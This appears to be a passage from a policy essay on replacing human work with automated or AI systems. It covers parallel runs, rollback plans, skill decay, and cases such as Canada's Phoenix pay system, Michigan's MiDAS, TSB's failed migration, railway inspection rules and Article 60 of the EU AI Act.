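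Chesterman nevertheless concluded that the board should have delayed. It had been so afraid of LATTICE collapsing that it considered nothing else, and it had not seriously looked for ways to keep the system going. Most of the risks listed in March 2010 had already appeared in a September 2007 assessment. By March 2010, LATTICE had run for about 18 months without the supplier's support. A team inside the government was maintaining it and would have continued.

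Those 18 months don't prove that LATTICE would have survived another six. But the board could have compared the two dangers with a rough calculation. A delay is worthwhile if

cost of delay + (chance that the old system fails × harm if it does) < fall in the chance of a bad launch × harm of a bad launch

Suppose a six-month delay costs $6 million, based on Berenyi's figure. The other numbers here are made up. LATTICE has a 10 percent chance of failing during the delay, which would do $100 million of harm. Six months of testing and repairs reduce the chance of a bad launch from 50 to 20 percent, and a bad launch does $300 million of harm. Waiting then has an expected cost of $16 million and avoids an expected $90 million of harm, so the board should wait. If the other figures stay the same, it should launch at once only if LATTICE has more than an 84 percent chance of failing during the delay.

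The weak point is the assumption that six more months would help. The project had already missed its date by a year and a half, and testers were still finding hundreds of defects. If a delay would reduce the chance of a bad launch by only two percentage points, the right side falls to $6 million and waiting no longer makes sense. A board that wants to delay therefore needs a plan for the extra time, such as comparing every employee's pay on a version that nobody is allowed to change.

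It can also make a collapse less harmful. If the old payroll fails, the bank could repeat the previous fortnight's payments while staff work out the corrections. Many people would get slightly wrong amounts, but they could pay their rent. With such a plan, the board would have had less reason to fear that LATTICE would fail.

Sometimes the old system really is about to stop working, for example because there are no spare parts left. The organisation may then have to launch the new system even though it did not meet the criteria. It can still start with employees whose pay is simple, hire people to correct errors and say openly that the new system did not pass.

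### Outside approval for food-assistance systems

American states run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. The federal Food and Nutrition Service oversees the program, including states' replacement of the computer systems used to decide who gets assistance. In 2008 Congress required states to test new SNAP systems adequately. The resulting federal regulation, 7 CFR 277.18, took effect on 3 March 2014.

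A state tests the system, pilots it in a limited area, and then extends it to everyone. The Food and Nutrition Service must approve the results before the pilot and again before the full launch. In its guidance, the agency tells states to set objective criteria before testing begins and to justify each decision in a written evaluation. A state can't simply report that it's ready, as the Phoenix project did.

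The Food and Nutrition Service's *Testing Rule Synopsis* (2013) says that states must also test how the system affects payment accuracy and eligible households' access to benefits. A system can calculate every benefit correctly even if some eligible people can't complete the new application form. Comparing old and new calculations would not reveal this problem, because the comparison includes only people who applied.

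Some criteria are numerical. The Food and Nutrition Service (2023) requires certain reports, including those on spending and participation, to be accurate 95 percent of the time. This standard does not apply to households' benefits, where a 5 percent error rate would be alarming. Before a statewide launch, the state should check its reports against data from the pilot, because test data may be unrealistic.

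The federal check relies on a pilot, which can show whether people manage to apply but exposes the first families to the new system's errors. A state could reduce that risk by also calculating those families' benefits in the old system during the pilot and investigating every difference before payment.

#### Rhode Island goes ahead anyway

The federal agency can withhold approval, but it doesn't operate the state's computers. Its power comes from the federal funding that states can claim for these systems. The eCFR's *State Systems Advance Planning Document (APD) process* sets the conditions for claiming it, and the Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP System Integrity Review Tool* describes adequate testing as a condition of continued funding.

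Rhode Island launched a new system for food assistance, Medicaid and other benefits on 13 September 2016, although the Food and Nutrition Service had warned the state in writing that it was not ready. The state had also reduced the staff who handled applications because it expected the system to save work. Thousands of applications piled up, and in December the American Civil Liberties Union sued over late food assistance.

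Threatening to withhold money is an awkward way to stop a launch, because the penalty comes after the harm and a large cut could hurt the households the rule is meant to protect. State officials may also doubt that the federal government would carry out the threat. A technical safeguard would be stronger. The outside body could hold one of the approvals needed to send the new system's payments to the bank, and the state would have to keep its old system ready to pay people if that approval didn't come.

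### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment system shows why someone must check a new system's decisions as well as whether the software runs. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a system that looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. It could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any employee examining the case. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repaying them.

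The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had some staff involvement.

A very small silent comparison could have exposed this. With an error rate of 85 percent, if an independent investigator had examined ten of the computer's findings, chosen at random, about eight or nine would have been wrong. The chance of all ten being right is less than one in a hundred million. Ruling out a rare error takes thousands of cases, but the agency could have found one this common in an afternoon or two.

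The 44 percent shows that employees who worked with the system's findings still got many cases wrong, so matching their decisions would have been a poor exit criterion. A sound check would have needed an investigator to start from the claimant's file and the law, without seeing the computer's answer.

The criterion for switching over should also be stricter for findings of fraud than for ordinary payment decisions. A claimant who is underpaid by $50 can usually get the money later, but one whom the state wrongly accuses of fraud may lose wages and tax refunds for years before anyone corrects the mistake. The agency could have let MiDAS flag suspicious claims and had a person make every finding of fraud until the checks showed that the flags were reliable.

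### A launch that did not happen

California halted a new payroll system before it could fail on the scale of Phoenix. In June 2012 the State Controller's Office began using the system to pay its own staff, about 1,300 of the roughly 240,000 state employees it was meant to serve. Errors in pay and deductions continued for eight months. In February 2013 the controller, John Chiang, ended the contract with SAP, the system's builder, and called off the wider launch.

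The pilot issued staff's actual pay, so they suffered from its errors. The state had also already spent about a quarter of a billion dollars on the project. But the project's managers were among the first people the new system paid, which must have made the errors hard to dismiss. The old system was still paying everyone else, so Chiang was able to move the office's staff back to it.

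## Keeping the old process usable after the switch

California's old payroll system was still in daily use when the state had to go back to it. Once an organisation has moved everyone to the new system, though, nobody needs the old process for daily work and it begins to decay. An organisation needs five things to be able to return to the old process permanently, whereas a backup plan is enough to get through a morning's outage.

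| What a return needs | How fast it decays | What slows the decay |
|---|---|---|
| People who can do the work | Staff start to leave within months, and unused skills fade at a rate that is hard to predict | Regular practice on real cases |
| Current data that the old process can read | From the first live day | Copying changes back, and keeping the original forms and timesheets |
| Working software and licences | Hardly at all for months, then suddenly when a contract ends or the rules change | Longer contracts, and the usual tax and security updates |
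| Legal authority to use the old process | Not at all until a law, contract or formal notice ends it | A contract clause that allows a return, and a late date for final notices |
| Someone entitled to order the return | Overnight, if a reorganisation or a memo removes the power | A named person with written conditions for using it |

An office needs all five at once to keep the old process usable. Old payroll software can keep running after its support contract expires, as Queensland's did, but without the new year's tax tables it will miscalculate pay from the first payday of the year. Weather observers may still know how to read a mercury thermometer, but the supply will run out because a treaty bans making and trading them. Canada had cut its pay advisers before Phoenix launched.

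### How the records drift apart

Suppose the payroll office with 2,000 employees switches to the new system on 1 April. That morning one employee changes bank accounts and another starts work, and only the new system records these changes. If there are 400 such changes a month and each takes six minutes to re-enter, going back to the old system after one month would take 40 hours of typing, and going back after six months would take 240. The office would also have to update the pay and tax totals.

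Some records from the new system won't fit the old one. If the old software allows one contract per person and the new one allows three, the office can't simply copy back the record of an employee with two part-time jobs. Information can also disappear. If the new system uses a single code for sick leave and for leave to look after a sick child, no program can later separate the two.

To avoid the typing, the office can have a program copy each day's changes into the old database. This works well for facts that mean the same in both systems, such as a bank account number. The program needs upkeep because an update to the new system can break the copying, and nobody may notice for months if nobody uses the old records. The office can check the copying with a reverse parallel run, in which the old software calculates a month's pay from the copied data and the office compares the result with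 what the new system paid.

Copying can also damage the old database with the same errors that made the office want to return to it. If a fault in the new system overwrites people's start dates, the old database will have the wrong dates by the next morning. The office therefore also needs dated backups of the old database, and it should store incoming timesheets and forms outside the new system. Clerks can then restore the last good copy and process whatever has arrived since. They still have to record the payments the new system made, including the wrong ones, or the old software will pay some people twice.

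### How fast skills fade

Some of the best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors who regularly used this software did worse without it.

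Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The introduction of AI was still associated with lower detection after statistical adjustment.

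*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way. It cautions that the study was not randomised, so a change in season or patient mix could explain the fall. The Polish researchers also reported a larger fall at centres that had started with higher detection rates. This could mean that skilled doctors have more to lose, or that those centres had an unusually good three months before the AI arrived.

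In a letter replying to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite earlier research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A larger Norwegian trial provides a more direct test. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

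| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Adjusting for such differences almost eliminated the gain. If the patient mix had shifted the other way, the doctors could have appeared to lose skill.

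The trial doesn't rule out some loss, either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly 5 percentage points, to about 23 percent, so the Polish and Norwegian results could both be consistent with a modest decline. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. There is also some evidence that trainees benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results after training with AI, though the study included only six doctors.

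For an office planning a possible return to the old process, the main limitation of these studies is that all the doctors kept doing colonoscopies. A benefits clerk who moves to another department stops deciding claims altogether, and the studies don't show how well that clerk would do after two years away. It seems prudent to assume that returning staff will be slower and make more mistakes at first, and to plan extra checks for their first weeks back.

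### Washington's trains go back to manual

The Washington Metro switched its whole railway from automatic to manual driving in 2009 and kept it manual for more than 15 years. Although people took over work that a machine had been doing, this is an imperfect example of returning to an old process, because the Metro was designed to run mainly on automatic from the start and always kept an operator in the cab.

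On 22 June 2009 Washington Metro's automatic control system failed to detect a stopped train, and the train behind ran into it. Nine people died, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Metro switched to manual driving immediately, the Associated Press (2010) reported. Its operators were in practice because they had already been driving manually for the first hour of each morning and wherever crews were working on the track, a Metro spokesman said in an article carried by the rail union BLET.

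Metro had once abolished this practice. The NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) describes how Metro began weekly manual driving in 1988 to keep operators familiar with it, and in 1991 added manual driving on the first trip of each day. In November 1995 managers cancelled both without waiting for the engineers' tests, because trains were developing flat spots on their wheels and manual driving was the suspected cause. They also told controllers to allow manual driving only in an emergency, even in bad weather.

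Trains overran station platforms 14 times in the 17 days before the change and 85 times in December, though other factors may have contributed to the increase. On 6 January 1996, in snow, a controller repeatedly asked the superintendent to let operators drive manually, and the superintendent refused each time. A train then slid through the last station on the line and hit a parked train, killing the moving train's operator. After only seven weeks, operators would still have known how to drive manually, but they weren't allowed to.

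The NTSB concluded that managers had not considered the operators' need to stay proficient. It also acknowledged that people had caused most of Metro's accidents and the automatic system had caused few, so manual practice carries some risk.

Metro returned to manual driving quickly in 2009, but the change caused jerky rides and extra wear on the trains, according to Metro documents quoted in WTOP's *Metro acknowledges smoother rides would be better, but don’t expect them soon* (2017). The control centre also had to keep trains properly spaced, and WTOP's *Metro only now planning to add staff to implement 2009 changes* (2017) reports that it had received no extra staff for this in eight years. When automatic driving resumed on the Red Line, the end-to-end trip became eight minutes shorter, according to The Washington Times (2025).

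By 2017, Metro's ability to run trains automatically had decayed. Many operators and mechanics had never worked with automatic driving, and Metro hired consultants to check whether years of upgrades were still compatible with it. Vantuono's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* describes how the lines returned to automatic driving one after another between December 2024 and June 2025. Operators still drive manually in bad weather, which keeps them in practice. APTA's *Training of Rail Operating Employees* (2003), an American public transport standard, was revised in September 2025 and now includes an instruction for agencies with automatic trains to "consider" requiring manual driving at a set frequency. Agencies that consider the requirement can comply without adopting it.

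### TSB gives up its way back

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, gave up its right to use its old computer platform before it knew whether the new one worked. It was replacing one platform with another, so clerks' skills hardly mattered. The old platform belonged to Lloyds, TSB's former owner, and TSB had the right to use it until July 2024.

On 10 April 2018 TSB's board approved a formal notice that committed the bank to leaving its old platform. It moved most of its services and customer data to a platform built by its Spanish owner, Sabadell, over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transfer succeeded, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes the move as irreversible.

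The notice had ended the legal right to stay on Lloyds' systems, but even without it, outdated records would have made a return difficult. Customers were soon making payments from accounts on the new platform, so Lloyds' copy of those accounts would have been out of date within hours. A return would also have needed the cooperation of Lloyds, a competitor with its own customers to serve.

TSB may not have been right to go back even if it could. Some of the online problems improved greatly within three days, and a rushed return might have caused new ones. But the bank did not resume normal business until 10 December, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022). By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The two regulators later fined it £48.65 million in total.

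A bank that can't go back to its old system has to prepare for a long failure. TSB's incident instructions covered only the first 48 hours, and its practice exercises assumed that staff would solve problems within a few days, but many of the actual problems took weeks. TSB told the regulator that it would not have gone ahead with the switch if it had thought a failure on this scale could happen.

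Moving customers in several large groups would have left most of them on the Lloyds platform while TSB repaired the new one. But the first groups might not have revealed faults that appear only under a heavy load, and running two platforms would have cost more. TSB could also have tried to negotiate a right to stay on the Lloyds platform for some months after a failed move. Lloyds would presumably have charged for that, so TSB would have had to decide how much being able to go back was worth.

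### What a way back is worth

Suppose it costs an agency 200,000 a month to keep its old process usable. While the process exists, a return costs 1 million. Once it is gone, the agency would have to hire and train people and rebuild the software, which would cost 21 million. Keeping it therefore saves 20 million if the agency has to return, and nothing if it doesn't. If p is the chance of having to return in a given month, keeping the old process pays when

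p × 20 million > 200,000

p > 1%

Economists call the value of being able to decide later *option value*. If the monthly chance is 3 percent, the option is worth 600,000 a month and costs 200,000.

A monthly chance of 1 percent amounts to about 11 percent a year. The agency can't estimate a chance this small from its own record. By the rule of three, two trouble-free years (24 months) rule out only a monthly chance above about 12 percent, and ruling out 1 percent would take 300 such months, or 25 years. The agency has to rely on what happened to other organisations with similar systems, and on what it knows about the year ahead.

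The risk over the whole year ahead matters because the old process is hard to reopen once closed. Suppose the chance of having to return to it is 0.5 percent in October and in November but 10 percent in December, when the new system handles its first year-end. The risk in October alone doesn't justify the cost of keeping the old process that month, but an agency that closes it then won't have it in December. Keeping it for all three months costs at most 600,000 and saves about 2.2 million on average.

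#### When skills fade

The calculation so far assumes a return always costs 1 million while the old process exists. If the agency pays for software and desks but lets the clerks gradually leave, that cost will rise. The table assumes it rises by 500,000 a month.

| Months after cutover | Cost of a return | Saving compared with 21 million | Monthly chance above which keeping it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
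| 0 | 1 million | 20 million | 1% |
| 12 | 7 million | 14 million | 1.4% |
| 24 | 13 million | 8 million | 2.5% |
| 36 | 19 million | 2 million | 10% |

After three years the agency is still paying 200,000 a month for very little benefit. By then it should either close the old process or pay for practice in using it. Suppose practice costs another 50,000 a month and keeps the cost of returning to the old process at 3 million. This would save 10 million if the agency had to return after two years. At that point, practice is worth paying for if the chance of having to return in any given month is above 0.5 percent.

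#### Harms without a price

The 21 million covers only the agency's own costs, but families may also go without benefits while the agency rebuilds the old process. If the agency values the extra harm from this delay at 20 million, the threshold falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, though any such figure is arbitrary when the harm may include a family losing its home.

It may be better to set a limit first, for example that no claimant should wait more than two weeks for a correct payment, and then look for the cheapest arrangement that meets it. Managers then have to ask how long returning to the old process would take, a question that a sum of money can hide. Keeping the old process also has drawbacks that have no price attached, since the clerks standing by for a failure could be helping people with their applications.

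### Double running, samples and rehearsals

An agency has several ways to keep its staff in practice. Suppose it receives 100,000 claims a year and a clerk needs half an hour for each. The figures below cover staff hours but not software and licences, which every method needs.

| Method | Clerks' hours a year | What it preserves | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full double running | 50,000 | Skills, enough staff and up-to-date records | Very little, although clerks may grow careless if their answers never count |
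| Permanent human sample of 2 percent | 1,000 | The skills of a small group, and a continuing check on the new system | The ability to handle the full workload |
| Two rehearsals a year, each with a week's claims | About 1,900, plus preparation | Knowledge of whether the data, software and chain of command work together | Skills between rehearsals |

Running both processes in full takes about 31 full-time clerks. Few agencies will pay for that for long. Canada shortened its transition to Dayforce partly to avoid running two pay systems for years.

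For a permanent sample, the agency sends a random 2 percent of claims to clerks who decide them without seeing the new system's answer. If ten clerks share these 2,000 claims a year, each decides about four a week. In an emergency, the ten could work on claims full time and decide about 32,000 a year, roughly a third of the total. The agency would then need a rule for which claims come first, and the clerks would also have to train others.

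A random sample contains few unusual claims, and a type that makes up one claim in a thousand will appear only about twice a year. The agency should therefore add some hard cases and leave them out when it estimates the new system's error rate. It also seems best to let the clerk's decision take effect in the sampled cases, after someone has adjudicated any discrepancy. Clerks will probably take more care over a real decision, and the agency keeps its routine for issuing decisions by hand.

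The agency also needs to rehearse bringing back the whole old process, which a sample of this kind doesn't test. In the rehearsal, the person with the authority gives the order, technicians restore the records, and clerks decide a full week's claims, about 1,900 of them. The new system can continue to issue the official decisions. The agency needs 31 clerks for that week, and if it can find only 12, a return would take much longer than its plan assumes. At least one rehearsal should start from records several months out of date, because a serious fault may go unnoticed that long.

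A sample and two rehearsals together take about 2,900 hours a year, or 6 percent of the work of full double running. They guard against different risks, so an agency that has time for only one should choose the one that addresses its greatest weakness. It should start with the sample if its experienced clerks are close to retirement, or with a rehearsal if nobody has opened the old database since the cutover. If a rehearsal fails and the agency won't pay to fix what went wrong, it should remove the old process from its emergency plans and work out how it would pay people without it.

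## Whether a required parallel period prevents dependence or delays it

Few organisations will pay for years to maintain an old process they hope never to need. A law could at least make them run both processes side by side before they switch, as American regulators required of the largest banks and as McCradden would like for medical AI. It might keep an organisation from depending on a bad system. But it might only delay the dependence, or keep a better system out of use while the old process's mistakes harm people.

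### The case for a compulsory run

A fault is much cheaper to correct while the old process is still the one in use. Suppose a new payroll system leaves out the night premium for 300 workers. If the office notices during a shadow deployment, the supplier fixes the software. If the office notices three months after the cutover, it also has to correct 900 payslips and deal with workers who couldn't pay their rent.

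Requiring a parallel period helps because a careful firm can lose out to a hasty one. Suppose two insurers each plan to replace their claims staff with an AI agent, and a proper comparison would cost each of them 1 million and half a year's savings. The insurer that skips it can cut its prices first. Neither wants to be the only one testing, though each might be willing to test if the other did. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this kind of pressure across the economy and warn that firms with strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. A law that requires both insurers to test removes the advantage of skipping the comparison.

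A required parallel run also gives outsiders results to examine and a chance to object before the new system replaces the old process. The Phoenix executives could cancel their trial because no law required one.

### The case that it only sets a date for dependence

If managers know that a parallel run will end in December, they can start planning for the switch before then. The agency stops replacing clerks who leave, and a new clerk sees little point in learning the rules for widows' pensions. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*. People and firms invest less in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. By December the agency may have to switch whatever the comparison shows, because too few people can still do the work.

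Passing the test also shifts the burden of argument from the manager who wants to replace the agency's clerks to anyone who objects. A critic then has to explain why the agency should reject a system that has satisfied the law, even if the run measured only accuracy and nobody checked whether the agency could go back to using clerks.

If the candidate learns from examples, the clerks may also be training their replacement. The log contains real cases with the clerks' decisions, and adjudicators mark the ones the candidate got wrong. From these cases, the supplier can learn what the clerks know and its system doesn't. The agency could forbid the supplier to use them, but then the supplier couldn't repair the faults, which is a main purpose of the run. It would be more practical to let the supplier use them for repairs and to secure the agency's right to give the same log to a competing supplier.

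### The case against waiting

If the new system is better, a compulsory parallel run prolongs the errors of the human process. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and its clerks get 4 percent wrong, while the new system would get 2 percent wrong. A six-month run then leads to 1,000 more wrong decisions than an immediate switch would.

A parallel run can also favour a system that imitates the old process, because both must handle the same cases in a comparable form. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) warns that organisations that stop at partial automation may lock in forms, queues and approvals designed for people, and lose the larger gains from redesigning the work.

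But the agency doesn't know in advance that the candidate is better. Suppose there is a chance p that it would get 10 percent of claims wrong, and that the run would reveal this. If the agency could return to its clerks after six months, the run would prevent 3,000 additional wrong decisions in the bad case. Leaving aside the cost of the double work, it reduces the expected number of errors when

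p × 3,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000

p > 25%

If the agency needed two years to remove a bad system, the 3,000 would become 12,000 and the threshold would fall to about 8 percent. Canada has lived with Phoenix for ten years. The argument against waiting is therefore strongest where an organisation can quickly return to the human process, and weak where the new system replaces a whole department.

### Collingridge's dilemma

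David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, so many people rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

A parallel run is meant to show a new system's effects before anyone relies on it. It can reveal calculation errors, which appear from the first day, but not effects that begin only after the cutover, such as clerks forgetting the old rules, the supplier raising its price because the agency can't leave, or claimants learning to word their forms to suit the software.

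A law whose protection ends at the cutover therefore does not solve the later half of Collingridge's problem, that a technology is hard to change by the time its effects are known. The agency would have to keep the old process usable until some of those effects had time to appear, because the option value of the old process lies in being able to return to it.

### Many sound decisions and one bad result

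*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the worry from one organisation to a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of this work, firms and states have less reason to respond to people, and people lose the power to strike or to refuse an order. This can happen even if every AI system works as specified.

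A parallel run tests a new system only on the work of the agency that runs it. Suppose 50 benefits agencies each complete a careful parallel run and then switch, and each plans to hire experienced clerks from the others if its system fails. That plan could work for the first agency to switch, because the other 49 still employ clerks, but by the time the last one switches there are no clerks left to hire. If all 50 use the same supplier, one faulty update could also stop all their systems at once. None of the 50 parallel runs would have revealed either problem.

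The comparison may also undervalue human discretion. A clerk who gives a confused claimant an extra week to send in a form has broken the rule, so an adjudicator may record the extension as an error. Kulveit and colleagues think such discretion helps keep institutions responsive to human needs.

Their forecast is much more speculative than the example of the 50 agencies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Public failures could interrupt that progress, and Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings after they had harmed thousands of people.

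Dependence does not always mean a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes the goal of *governable dependence*, in which people keep the abilities they need to question a system, supervise it or recover from its failure. A firm that can no longer calculate its payroll by hand may meet this goal if it can check the results and move to another supplier, but an agency that can do neither does not.

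No single agency can manage the combined effect, but a regulator could count how many agencies can still work without AI. It could pay a few to stay in practice, much as the German weather service kept observers at its reference stations. Kulveit and colleagues support measuring human influence this way, but expect legal limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more a limit costs, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries without one may grow richer.

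### Railway inspectors and automated track inspection

American railways offer an unusual chance to test these arguments, because the law requires people to inspect the track and a regulator decides how much of that work machines may take over. Inspectors must examine much of the freight network twice a week. Automated equipment can also measure the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails.

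In 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, approved the first tests of automated measurement with fewer human inspections (FRA, 2025). Several railways never went below the legally required number of inspections, so their tests were close to parallel runs. The FRA allowed BNSF to expand its test in 2021 but turned down a similar request from Norfolk Southern in 2022. It later ended the other tests. An advisory group met 11 times to review the results but did not agree on a recommendation.

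In April 2025 the railways asked to reduce human inspections to twice a month, but the regulator agreed only to once a week, with automated measurement at least monthly. Leffler reports in *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* that the permission lasts five years and that CSX planned to start using it in July 2026.

So regulators do sometimes refuse, and the inspectors were still at work seven years after the first tests. This counts against the view that a compulsory period merely sets a date for the replacement. But the refusals may have depended on politics as well as evidence. *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* reports that the regulator had earlier turned down three railways' requests to expand their programmes, and had proposed that automated inspection must not eliminate jobs. The regulator had already presented its analysis of the test data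 in October 2023, so its more generous decision two years later was probably due in part to the change of government.

The delay may also have postponed safety improvements. According to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, the railways say that long tests showed better safety even with two human inspections a month. The regulator found potential safety benefits in automated measurement. But a railway could get those benefits by adding the machines without cutting human inspections, so they don't show that fewer human inspections are safe.

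The most useful part of the decision is an automatic return to full human inspection. If the equipment finds more than 2 defects per 100 miles, or more than 0.1 of a more serious type, the railway has to make that change the following week, without a manager having to admit failure and order it. The railways also send the regulator monthly data, which it publishes with its own analysis.

However, these limits count only defects that the equipment can find. The track workers' union objects that geometry is just a fraction of what can go wrong, according to *Automated Track Inspection Goes National* by Aii, a group that favours automated inspection. A cracked switch part that the equipment can't detect doesn't add to the count. The remaining weekly inspection may find the crack, and the railway has to report such defects, but they don't trigger a return. A better trigger would also count defects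 that inspectors find on track the equipment has just passed.

None of the decision's 14 conditions requires a railway to keep enough inspectors, either. The order to return to twice-weekly inspections would be automatic, but a railway might not have the staff to carry it out. One that needed 40 people for two inspections a week and has kept 20 can't double its inspections by the following week.

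Even a well-founded refusal works only if someone can enforce it. The bank supervisors had that power, but the federal officials who warned Rhode Island did not.

### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

European law does not require a parallel run before AI replaces staff, but Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets developers test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them or putting them into use. These include many systems that assess people for benefits, credit or jobs.

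The developer has to submit a test plan to a national authority. Where national law allows silent approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. Outside some police work, participants have to give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. After a serious incident, the developer must immediately reduce the danger or, failing that, suspend or end the test. The developer also needs a procedure for recalling the system.

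Unlike the bank rule, which set a minimum period, the EU AI Act sets a maximum. A test may last six months, and the developer can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. The limit stops a company from using a system indefinitely and calling it a test, but it can be too short to gather the evidence. A lender that needs 15 months to see who repays would have to stop before the last results came in. *Article 76* lets authorities waive the limit for tests in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which they supervise a system's development.

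Article 60 also requires that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". A shadow deployment easily meets this condition, but a pilot may not. An agency can reverse a refusal by paying the missing benefits, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

The condition in Article 60 protects people from individual decisions, but it doesn't stop the organisation from becoming dependent on the system. One competent official can overturn a bad decision, but overturning all of them takes a department, and Article 60 doesn't require anyone to keep that department.

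#### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended these tests to more products. Since August 2026, Article 60 of the EU AI Act has also covered AI in products such as medical devices, although the existing rules for testing those products still apply. A new Article 60a lets countries allow tests of AI in products such as cars, aircraft and machinery. It keeps Article 60's time limit and consent requirement, but not the condition that outputs can be reversed and disregarded.

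The condition was plausibly left out because nobody can undo a car's braking after the fact. But a test driver can still disregard the system and take the wheel, so that half of the condition would have made sense. Countries that allow such tests have to write their own detailed rules and could restore it.

The amendment also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A lender that introduces a credit model before the December 2027 deadline can generally keep using it without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This rewards companies for launching early, although a compulsory test is supposed to remove the pressure to do so.

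### Proposals to protect workers

Employers are not waiting for such rules before cutting jobs they attribute to AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that US employers had cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026 by the end of November, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Three states require companies to disclose when AI is behind layoffs, but disclosure doesn't establish whether the AI can do the work.

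Most recent proposals would give workers notice or a say. As introduced, California's SB 951 would require 90 days' notice of mass layoffs caused by AI or automation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings*. An office with 50 cases a day could use that time to rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000. But the bill would require only notice, and employers have usually made their decision by the time they give it. A second bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Public Employment and Retirement's *AB 2656* (2026), would require public employers to notify unions at least 45 days before acting to develop, buy or use generative AI for union members' work.

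Australia's Finance Sector Union wants employers to consult workers before any trial, including on whether the change should go ahead at all (*A digital just transition*, 2025). Employers would have to answer in writing but could still proceed. The union also wants dismissals to be a last resort. It wants regular reviews after the switch, a period that a parallel run doesn't cover. These would be monthly at first and then every six months.

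The proposal closest to a compulsory test is a model contract clause from AFGE, a union of US federal employees. It would require a pilot of any AI that affects members' working conditions before an agency used it everywhere, but the pilot need not compare the AI with the staff's own work. A clause requiring the union's consent would give workers more power. Tsipursky (2026), in *Union contracts are becoming HR's AI governance playbook*, reports that the journalists' union NewsGuild has 85 to 90 contracts with AI provisions, and that many include some mix of notice, bargaining, consent and limits on replacement.

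### Choosing a rule

Lawmakers could combine several rules, since each leaves a different gap.

| Rule | What it achieves | How an employer could get around it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | Covers a full cycle of work, and outsiders can easily check the dates | Run down the old process and switch on the last day | Delays good systems as long as bad ones |
| Exit based on evidence | A poor system can't pass just by waiting | Define errors narrowly or leave out difficult cases | The run may go on for years |
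| No dismissals during the run | Slows the loss of people who know the old process | Leave vacancies unfilled, then dismiss staff the day after | Wages for double work |
| Permanent human sample | Keeps a small group in practice and checks the system after the cutover | Give the group only easy cases | Some staff time every year |

The critics' description best fits a rule that sets only a fixed length for the parallel period, because the employer just has to wait. If ending the period depends on evidence, a regulator has a real chance to refuse, provided someone independent judges the results. But the employer can still let the old process decay in the meantime.

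A ban on dismissals slows that decay and may also make the comparison less biased, because clerks who will lose their jobs if the new system passes have a reason to exaggerate its faults. But clerks also leave voluntarily. If 15 percent of an agency's 31 clerks leave each year and nobody replaces them, only about 22 remain after two years. It would be better to require a minimum number of trained clerks until the new system has handled its first full year.

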